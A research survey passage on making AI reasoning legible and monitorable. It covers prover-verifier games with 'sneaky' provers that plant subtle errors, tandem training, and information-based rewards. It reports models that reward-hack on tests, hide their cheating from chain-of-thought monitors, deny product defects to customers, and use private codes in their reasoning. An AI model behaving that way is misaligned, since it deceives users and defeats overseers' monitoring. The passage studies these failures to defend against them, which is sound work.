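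A rule against every reward on the reasoning text is too broad. Training can still change a trace that isn't graded, and in DeepSeek's trial, the run without a language reward deteriorated. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on preventing training on the trace, because fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, or rewards on answers that also affect the reasoning, could easily matter more than a little accidental grading.

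A small reward on form is defensible if a simple program can compute it and it doesn't depend on the model's intentions. It should also stop rewarding improvement once the text is good enough. Under the bonus that Wang and colleagues used, a trace with 95% of its steps in French gets the same reward as one with 100%. A penalty on every token has no such limit. Giving the bonus only for correct answers, as Dobler and colleagues did, removes the incentive to write fluent text that doesn't solve the problem. Developers should keep the monitors they rely on for oversight out of training altogether.

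Training can also encourage readable reasoning without scoring the text. In the tandem method of Jiao and colleagues, the model in training writes each solution together with a frozen copy of itself from before RL, and a coin flip decides which of them writes each word. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the update changes only the model in training. If that model starts using shorthand that the weaker frozen copy can't continue, the pair will tend to get the answer wrong.

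On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 54.9% of problems within four attempts when working alone, against 55.6% with ordinary RL. When it alternated reasoning steps with its old copy, it kept 99.8% of that score, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary model. Its traces were also 8.6% less surprising per token to the old copy. A KL penalty did not make the text more predictable at $\beta = 0.001$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it made the text more predictable but lowered accuracy by more than five points.

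Predictability to a small model is only a rough proxy for legibility to a person, and the partner may succeed by correcting errors or solving the problem in its own way. But unlike a word counter, the method provides some resistance to encoded reasoning. If the partner has to act on a sentence, the sentence's ordinary meaning must be enough for it to continue the reasoning, though a hidden meaning that the partner can safely ignore would survive.

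## Prover-verifier games: rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes a solution, and a weaker model (the verifier) scores how likely it is to be right. This differs from tandem training, where the weaker model has to continue the strong model's reasoning. The prover can raise its score by writing steps the verifier can check, or by fooling the verifier. To make fooling harder, the game also trains a prover to fool the verifier on purpose, then trains the verifier on the solutions that fooled it.

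### From interactive proofs to written solutions

The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a trustworthy verifier with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) uses neural networks for both roles. The prover always argues for the answer "yes", and the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, so the two cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

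In one of their toy tasks, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there and judge for itself. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to deceive it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim, whereas one trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none.

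The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no" to suit that problem, and it learns nothing about checking. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because any informative strategy would help the verifier spot false claims. If both commit at once, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium is a reliable proof system only when the verifier commits first and the problem appears afterwards.

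Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their verifier judges a whole written solution to a mathematics problem. The prover tries to convince the verifier of a correct solution in its "helpful" role and an incorrect one in its "sneaky" role.

### Completeness, soundness and the two rewards

Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right final answer to problem $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let $h$ and $s$ be the helpful and sneaky provers. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover checkable if two properties hold for every problem $x$:

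$$\text{Completeness:}\quad c(x,h(x)) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ v(x,h(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness:}\quad c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every prover } \pi' \in \mathcal{H}$$

Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that no prover in the family $\mathcal{H}$ can get a wrong solution accepted. The family contains models of the same kind as the helpful prover, so soundness does not guarantee that the verifier would reject a stronger prover's wrong solutions.

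The verifier's reward is highest when its scores match the truth for both roles:

$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x)))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that is zero only when the score equals the correctness. The prover's reward is

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x)))\big]$$

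The second argument of $r$ is 1 when the solution fits the prover's role, meaning that the helpful prover's answer is right or the sneaky prover's answer is wrong. The function must always give a higher reward to a solution that fits its role than to one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must give a higher reward for a higher verifier score.

The theorem concerns a game in which the verifier commits to a scoring rule and the provers then make their best reply. The theorem is that the players are in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The main step of the proof is to suppose that the verifier would give some credit to a wrong solution. The sneaky prover, which replies second, could then earn more by switching to that solution, so the players were not in equilibrium.

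Real models break several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem lets the provers be any mapping from problems to solutions, but a language model can produce only some of these mappings and picks its words partly at random. The verifier can therefore still be fooled by wrong solutions that the sneaky prover never finds. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which a small model may not be able to do, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) relaxed the 2021 version's restrictions on the players' strategies and constructed a problem for which equilibrium was neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. They repaired the result by basing the players' objectives on the verifier's worst-case error, but ordinary training minimises average error.

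The definitions also don't guarantee legibility. Both properties depend only on final answers, so a verifier that could solve every problem by itself would satisfy soundness without reading the steps. The helpful prover could then write gibberish followed by the right answer. The game encourages readable steps only if the verifier is too weak to judge answers without them.

### One round of training

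Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The data were GSM, a set of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT wrote. They split the problems in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same one.

In each round, the researchers train the verifier first. They collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They then train the verifier on pairs of one right and one wrong solution, raising the probability that it ranks the right one higher. That probability is $\sigma(V_1 - V_2)$, where $V_1$ is the right solution's score, $V_2$ is the wrong solution's score, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. These scores can be any real number, unlike those in the theorem,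 which lie between 0 and 1.

The round then trains the prover. For each problem, a prompt randomly assigns it the helpful or sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it must include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The prover writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and a program checks the final answers. RL then updates the prover, with a small KL penalty. In the main runs, the round stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Both models then return to their starting weights, and only the collected solutions carry over to the next round.

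The reward that worked best first subtracts the batch's average from each verifier score. If the result $V'$ is zero or less, the solution gets a reward of −1 regardless of its answer. If $V'$ is positive, the reward is $V'$ when the solution fits the prover's role and $-V'$ when it doesn't.

Take an invented problem about the cost of 240 units at 3.10 each, plus 60 for delivery. The right answer is 804. Suppose the same four solutions turn up in a batch for each role, with an average score of 1.0:

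| Solution | Answer | Verifier score | $V'$ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "240 × 3.10 = 744, and 744 + 60 = 804" | right | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| B: "240 × 3.10 = 734, and 734 + 60 = 794" | wrong | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| C: "With delivery on top, 804" | right | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| D: "240 + 60 = 300, and 300 × 3.10 = 930" | wrong | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

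The helpful prover learns to write solutions like A, and the sneaky prover learns to write solutions like B, which enter the verifier's training data in the next round. The verifier would currently rank C above B with a probability of only $\sigma(0.2 - 1.6)$, or about 20%, so training pushes it strongly toward detecting that 240 × 3.10 isn't 734.

In the helpful role, C gets a lower reward than B although C is right and B is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately violated the theorem's first condition in this way to put convincingness first. They also tried a reward closer to the theorem, which equals the verifier's score when a solution fits the role and −2 when it doesn't. The verifier did not become steadily harder to fool with that reward, probably because the two roles drifted into different styles and it could learn to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. A tiny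 classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout this training. With the reward in the table, it could do so by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did little better than chance.

This competition makes the game somewhat resistant to encoded reasoning. If the helpful prover marked its right answers with a private signal, the sneaky prover would be rewarded for copying the signal, and the verifier would have to stop relying on it. This protects only against signals about correctness. A correct solution could still carry a hidden message about something else, and the game would not train the verifier to score it lower.

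### Accuracy, robustness and human checkers

Training the prover only for correct answers produced the highest accuracy but the least readable solutions. They grew longer as the prover solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. In the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds and its solutions stayed coherent.

To test whether text that a small model can check is also easier for people to check, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each. They excluded four whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Over the rounds, contractors became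 faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they judged them as accurately as those of the starting model.

This is the best evidence for the method, because nobody trained the prover on human judgements of clarity. But the contractors could have solved these problems themselves with a little more time, so the test shows that the text saves effort, not that people could check work beyond their own ability.

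The wrong solutions in the main human test were also the helpful prover's unintended errors. Only a pilot study with ten people included the sneaky prover's solutions. Participants' accuracy on these fell over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or learning may have affected the result. In one sneaky solution from a late round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gives 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. This is the only error, but it raises each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

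The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps needed to find a weakness. The count generally rose over the rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a tenth as much compute as that one remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth and last round. Withstanding these attacks doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, since a longer or cleverer attack might still succeed.

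The sneaky role may matter for legibility. One variant had no roles and rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score. The verifiers still became somewhat more robust, but people in the pilot study did not judge the later solutions more accurately than the earlier ones.

### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained with OpenAI's prover-verifier game was about 60% accurate, while the model trained only for correctness was about 80% accurate. This gap of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training for readable solutions. OpenAI reports that the game kept half of the improvement from correctness-only training, which would place the starting model's accuracy near 40%.

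Kirchner and colleagues introduced the term "legibility tax", citing Jan Leike's 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The essay doesn't use that phrase, but it defines a performance tax as the capability a model loses by becoming better aligned. It also proposes a more practical measure, the extra inference compute needed to make up the loss. If a developer always has to generate two solutions and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Nobody has measured OpenAI's legibility tax this way. The game produces a verifier that could choose between solutions, so it seems possible to recover some of the lost accuracy with extra compute. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, while alignment research might tolerate a tenfold or even hundredfold tax.

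Part of the legibility tax in OpenAI's experiment may arise because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, with no separate place to try out untidy ideas. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear justification.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correct answers only and then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's text and rewrites the text for a small verifier. Its reward requires it to keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer so that it can avoid it, writes convincing solutions that lead to wrong answers. A matching theorem shows that equilibrium now requires completeness, soundness and a translator that always preserves the solver's answer. Completeness is also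 a weaker condition here, because the verifier must accept translations of right answers but the solver doesn't have to be right every time.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the models scored as follows:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
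| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This is mostly a result of the design, since a model that copies the answer can hardly lower the accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the rewritten text easier to check.

The paper's own example gives some cause for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the translator wrote out every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it wrote that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then gave the answer 168 without the addition. The trained sneaky translator gave almost the same two steps and then the answer 126. The translator had dropped the addition, which is the one step that separates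 the right solution from the wrong one. This is a single easy problem, but it shows that shorter and tidier text can have lower coverage.

The experiment makes it likely that separating the solver from the translator reduces the tax, but the drop from 57.0% to 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its polished solution with no earlier reasoning to draw on, while the translator started from the solver's full working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. Their ordinary game also kept only about a quarter of the improvement from correctness training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment, and they stopped it after four rounds. A fairer baseline would let the prover reason privately before writing for the verifier.

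### A checkable solution is not a record of the reasoning

The main objection to these games is that a model's justification for an answer can have nothing to do with how it found the answer. The purchasing assistant that chose Northfield to please the manager could write a flawless comparison of prices and delivery times. If Northfield was the right choice, the verifier should accept the comparison, and the assistant would earn full reward without mentioning the manager.

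Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit. In their terms, a reader can verify a legible solution without considering how the prover reasoned about it. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but mean only that it repeats the solver's final answer. Neither experiment measured faithfulness in the usual sense.

Prover-verifier games are better suited to checking finished work than to watching for bad intentions. If a proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by insight or by luck. The same holds for a program, provided that the check covers everything the program does. But a monitor that looks for deception needs to know why an agent acted.

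The objection applies less to OpenAI's original experiment, because the prover wrote only the solution before its answer, so some of the arithmetic probably did depend on the written steps. That argument is weaker for newer models, which can do far harder problems than these without writing anything.

For the same reason, though, the game could remain useful when models no longer write out their reasoning. A model that reasons entirely in its internal vectors could still write a justification afterwards, and a verifier could score it.

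The decoupled version also keeps the solver frozen and separate, so optimizing the translation can't alter the solver's trace or teach the solver to hide its intentions. Kirchner and colleagues mention this as a reason to prefer translation. But the game doesn't keep the solver's trace readable either, so a developer who relies on that trace for monitoring needs another way to protect it.

Hammond and Adam-Day point out that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the model might also use this skill on people. In OpenAI's experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were a single network with different prompts, so the model that learned to explain clearly also practised writing plausible errors. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because of this sharing. A developer could train the sneaky prover as a separate model and keep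 it private, but would have to watch for differences in style that let the verifier tell the two provers apart without checking the mathematics.

### Problems without an answer key

Both experiments rely on known final answers, which are available for school mathematics but not for most work that people want checked. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write clearly elsewhere, but they didn't test this.

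The closest attempt on harder problems is a system for mathematical proofs, which may have no final number to compare. Human experts graded proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to predict these grades and list each proof's faults. Because the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right grade while inventing the faults, they also trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults were real. Including its judgement in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, without changing the accuracy of the grades.

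The model that generates proofs then trains against the verifier. It has to assess its own proof as well, and its reward, apart from a check on format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

A model that writes a worthless proof receives no reward if it claims the proof is perfect, but it can still receive 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately.

For the last two iterations, Shao and colleagues replaced human grading with an automated procedure. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof. If enough runs found faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof received the lowest grade any run gave. If no run found a confirmed fault, it received a 1. In assessments by experts, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates,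 where the best human score was 90.

These results show that a model rewarded for rigorous written steps can also perform strongly on hard problems. They are less informative about legibility to a weaker reader, because there was no sneaky prover and the generator started each iteration as a copy of the verifier, so the two were equally capable. In OpenAI's experiment, a verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility. DeepSeek's verifier may avoid this because it is trained to grade the rigour of the argument, but a proof that satisfies it could still be too terse for a weaker verifier.

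Repeated checking also has drawbacks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight independent runs of its verifier accept it. Suppose the runs err independently and each misses a certain flaw 30% of the time. The chance that all eight miss it is then below one in 10,000. But if each run also wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, about a third of valid proofs will fail. The rule thus improves soundness but reduces completeness. It helps much less with a flaw that the verifier consistently misses, which is the kind a sneaky prover would look for.

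Other researchers have applied the adversarial idea to smaller parts of the reasoning. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator corrupts one step of a correct solution, and a critic has to catch it. To confirm that the altered step is wrong, SPC has a language model complete the solution several times from each version of the step. It keeps the pair only if the original step leads to a correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. This produces labels for individual steps without human graders, though the final answers must still be known. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) instead tests the prover. A critic points out a real error in a wrong solution or invents one in a correct solution, and the prover has to decide whether to change its answer.

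Code can be checked by a stronger kind of verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains a model on programs that come with formal specifications, exact mathematical descriptions of what each program must do. The checking software accepts a program only if it meets its specification, so a sneaky prover can't fool it. But people can still write the wrong specification, and the software accepts unreadable programs as readily as clear ones. For code without a specification, *AdverMCTS* (2026) sets a solver against an attacker that searches for tests the code will fail. This makes the search for programs more robust, but it doesn't train a model to explain them. Both approaches get more dependable answers by dropping the requirement that a weaker reader can follow the text, which had pushed the prover towards legibility.

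### When the prover outgrows the verifier

A prover-verifier game needs a gap in ability, but the gap can be too wide. In OpenAI's experiment, training worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into filler such as "Let us explain about some useful concepts." Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but some problems may be too hard for a small model to check. As provers improve, developers will probably have to use stronger verifiers, and text written for a stronger verifier may skip steps that a person needs. The human test covered only solutions from training with the verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute.

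Ordinary training doesn't seem to close the gap. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two small models progressively longer portions of traces from 12 open reasoning models and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate reasoning models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked eleventh in usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was a clear exception, as it tied for third in accuracy and wrote the most useful traces. Highly capable models can therefore write text that weaker models can use, but developers can't expect this without some incentive.

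Letting a weak verifier ask questions can help it. In complexity theory, a verifier that exchanges many messages with a prover can check a much larger class of problems than one that receives a single written proof. The verifier in OpenAI's game receives only the single proof. Hammond and Adam-Day tested questioning on Python programs, half of which had a subtle bug, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Protocols with several rounds of questions improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, because a better training scheme also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. With every protocol they tried, the same scheme also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on every attempt.

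## Rewarding reasoning that carries information about the answer

A prover-verifier game needs a second model to judge the text, and the prover may learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. Training against a monitor can fail in the same way. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a model, without using a judge, for writing a chain of thought that makes its own output more predictable. Developers don't have to list bad behaviours in advance, which helps because they often can't know what a monitor will need to look for.

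The reward is meant to discourage reasoning traces that don't match the model's final answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by mostly the same researchers, gives an example. One model was trained on mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. When asked how much of a melting snowball remained, it concluded in its trace that half remained, but answered −50. A monitor that read the trace judged the attempt genuine. A model trained with the new reward also concluded that half remained, but answered 1/2. The correct answer was 1/5, so both models were wrong, but only the second model's trace showed what its answer would be.

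### How the reward works

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The version used here asks how much the trace $Z$ reveals about the output $O$ to someone who has already read the prompt $X$:

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X,Z)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. If the prompt alone determines the output, the trace carries no information. If the prompt leaves two equally likely outputs and the trace determines which one follows, the trace carries one bit.

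An exact calculation would have to cover every trace the model might write, so training estimates the quantity from samples. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ traces, each followed by an output. It then computes the probability of every output after every trace. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability of output $i$ after trace $k$, the reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \cdots + p_{in})/n}$$

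where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. The fraction compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces.

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes two traces, one followed by "Northfield" and the other by "Easton", and each name is a single token. "Northfield" has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If "Northfield" has probability 0.5 after both traces, the reward is zero. The reward is negative when an output is less likely after its own trace than after the others.

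This reward has a gap because it counts only information that the prompt doesn't already supply. In the same example, suppose the remark about the manager makes the assistant choose Northfield every time, whatever it writes. "Northfield" then has a probability near 1 after every trace, so no trace earns a reward, and training gives the assistant no reason to mention the manager.

### Weak traces and private codes

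The average information in a group of reasoning traces can rise just because the good traces get better, but a monitor is most likely to fail on the worst ones. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. The most informative quarter of the traces all get the same reward, so differences among them no longer affect training. When they used the plain average instead, both the mean and the worst-case monitorability scores were lower in every comparison.

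The other addition deals with private codes. The assistant could write about the weather before choosing Easton and about music before choosing Northfield. Its traces would predict its outputs perfectly and tell a reader nothing. To discourage this, the method penalises changes in which outputs follow a given trace. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence from $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the starting model:

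$$\chi^2 = \sum_o \frac{\big(\pi(o \mid x,z) - \pi_0(o \mid x,z)\big)^2}{\pi_0(o \mid x,z)}$$

Suppose that after a remark about the weather, the starting model chooses each supplier half the time. If the trained model chooses Easton 95% of the time after the same remark, the divergence is 0.81, about twice the budget of 0.4 in one of the experiments. Reversing an established meaning produces a much larger divergence. If the starting model chooses Easton only 1% of the time after a trace that recommends Northfield, and the trained model chooses it 90% of the time, the divergence is 80.

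A limit on the overall mix of outputs would not have this effect, because the assistant could swap the meanings of its traces and still choose each supplier as often as before.

The penalty discourages a private code but doesn't rule one out. In the weather example, the trained model could choose Easton 81% of the time without exceeding the budget. The penalty also doesn't restrict which traces the model writes, so training could favour obscure text that the starting model already interprets usefully. If the starting model already uses a private code, the penalty helps preserve it, which matters when training is meant to repair a damaged model, since that model is the starting point.

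### Repairing three kinds of damage

Anwar and colleagues first damaged GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by training it to reason briefly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 200 steps of this training cut the median trace from 881 tokens to 261. A language model graded legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The researchers then trained the model with the information reward and a divergence budget of 1, starting either from this model or from a copy saved after 100 steps of compression. They compared how much of the lost score came back with how much of the saving in tokens remained:

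| Test set | Steps of compression | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 100 | 74.6% | 37.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 200 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general exam questions) | 100 | 78.9% | 35.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 200 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 100 | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| AIME | 200 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Compressing for fewer steps worked about as well as compressing for 200 steps and then repairing the model. On GPQA-Diamond, the model saved after 100 steps, with no repair, scored 3.62 with a median of 367 tokens, while the repaired model scored 3.66 with 384. The two were almost identical on MMLU-Pro, and on AIME the 100-step model scored slightly higher with slightly shorter traces. The repair therefore roughly undid half of the compression, which is still useful to someone who has only the compressed model.

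Compression had also nearly doubled the model's controllability, from 3.2% to 6.1% after adjusting for length. Repair made the traces more informative but left controllability between 6.0% and 7.0%. That is still a warning sign, because *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) finds that controllable traces can reveal less even in models not trained to evade a monitor.

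The coding experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on short Python problems and hide this from a monitor. A program counted as cheating if it passed the tests the model could see but failed the full set. The repair training used no reward for solving the problems and no feedback from the monitor. Afterwards, a monitor that saw only the traces tried to identify the cheating:

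| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass every test | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the penalty, the monitor caught more of the cheating, but only 23% of the programs it flagged were cheating, pooled over all runs, compared with 77% when training included the penalty. The choice between the two depends on how harmful false alarms are. Training without the penalty scores higher on Guan and colleagues' monitorability measure, 0.44 to 0.36. But it also damaged the model's coding. About 69% of the model's programs failed even the visible tests, compared with about 25% with the penalty.

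Even in the penalised version, the monitor misses almost two thirds of the remaining cheating. Undetected cheating still fell from 85% of all programs to 17%, partly because there was less cheating to catch.

The third kind of damage came from training on documents. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that taught them to hide product defects from customers, then on documents about a monitor that reads their reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's rate of undetected deception rose from 1.7% to 25.7%, although the documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning.

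Anwar and colleagues reproduced this damage and tried to reverse it. In one test, a customer asks whether the company has identified a privacy leak in a device. The damaged model reasons that no public advisory exists and answers "no", while the repaired model writes that internal reports confirm the leak and answers "yes". After the repair, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% across the test cases with a defect, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

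Without the penalty, the denials disappeared. The penalty measures change from the damaged model, so it can preserve bad behavior as well as good. The repair was also uneven across steps and runs. Denials had fallen to 14.1% by step 500 but were back at 24.5% by step 700, and runs differed widely. Attempts to produce the same damage in two other models failed, so the result comes from only one model.

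### Revelation and replacement

A model that cheats behind an innocent trace can become more predictable in two ways. It can behave as before but show in its trace what it is doing, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it can change its behaviour, for example by writing an honest solution with reasoning to match, which they call replacement. The reward itself doesn't favour either, and training tends to produce whichever one the starting model can already do and can reach more easily.

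The data show mostly replacement. Cheating fell by more than two thirds in the coding experiment, and denials fell by more than half in the other. To find the source of the change, the researchers had one model write the trace and another write the code. The damaged model solved 12.0% of the problems after its own traces but 47.6% after the repaired model's traces. The repaired model solved 48.2% after those same traces. It had therefore learned to write different traces, while the way a trace led to code had barely changed. This is also good evidence that the penalty worked as intended.

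There is also some evidence of revelation. The monitor might have caught a larger share of the remaining cheating only because the cases hardest to detect had disappeared. To check for this in the product-defect experiment, the researchers looked only at scenarios that produced denials both before and after repair. Detection in those scenarios rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so a change in the mix of scenarios can't explain the gain.

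Replacement is welcome, since honest code is better than openly dishonest code, but it is little evidence of whether the repaired model would disclose any misbehaviour that persisted. It also works only if the model can already produce an honest alternative. The model usually can on simple Python problems. On harder tasks it may not be able to, and the monitor would then have to rely on the model revealing its misbehaviour.

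### Models without deliberate damage

The reward also helps models that were not deliberately damaged, though by less. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests, then had two monitors predict from part of a trace whether the response that followed would be safe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose in every case. For the monitor that scored higher after training, it rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, from 68.1% to 73.4% on StrongREJECT, and from 64.5% to 69.8% on SORRY-Bench.

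SORRY-Bench is the most informative of the three because a general shift towards safe behaviour can't explain the gain there. The model's rate of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 21.9% to 22.8%. A classifier that read the model's internal activations also improved on all three sets, so the model's eventual behaviour became easier to predict from its activations as well as from its words.

Behaviour can become more predictable without the answer depending more on the trace. Xiong and colleagues found that when ordinary RL improved monitorability, the model often attended less to its reasoning when producing the answer. Anwar and colleagues tested dependence directly by cutting traces off at successive points and sampling many continuations from each. They counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than ten percentage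 points.

On GPQA-Diamond, the share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. On ethical judgements with a hint towards one answer, it rose from 24% to 32%, but the traces more than doubled in length and such passages made up a smaller share of the text. The researchers chose where to stop training after seeing that further training made the traces much longer still. These results are too weak to show that the training made the reasoning matter more.

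Longer traces may also explain some of the other gains, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, the undamaged model's score rose from 3.79 to 3.84 while its median trace grew by 44%. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the method's main drawback here is that it uses more tokens.

### Preventing the damage instead

The earlier paper used the information reward during the original RL, alongside a reward for the task and a reward for satisfying a monitor. Anwar and colleagues gave small models three tasks with loopholes. In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number. In Python, it ran only the visible tests. In the third task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean, and the checker only made sure that the result compiled, so a trivial statement would do. The table shows the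 final results without and with the information reward, and compares them with training on a reward that had no loophole:

| Task | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Correct outputs | Correct outputs with no loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.9% → 1.3% | 6.4% → 94.3% | 1.4% → 19.0% | 23.6% |
| Python | 72.0% → 11.9% | 28.5% → 88.9% | 25.4% → 71.2% | 78.3% |
| Lean | 98.4% → 25.8% | 0.8% → 51.2% | 0.6% → 23.3% | 34.1% |

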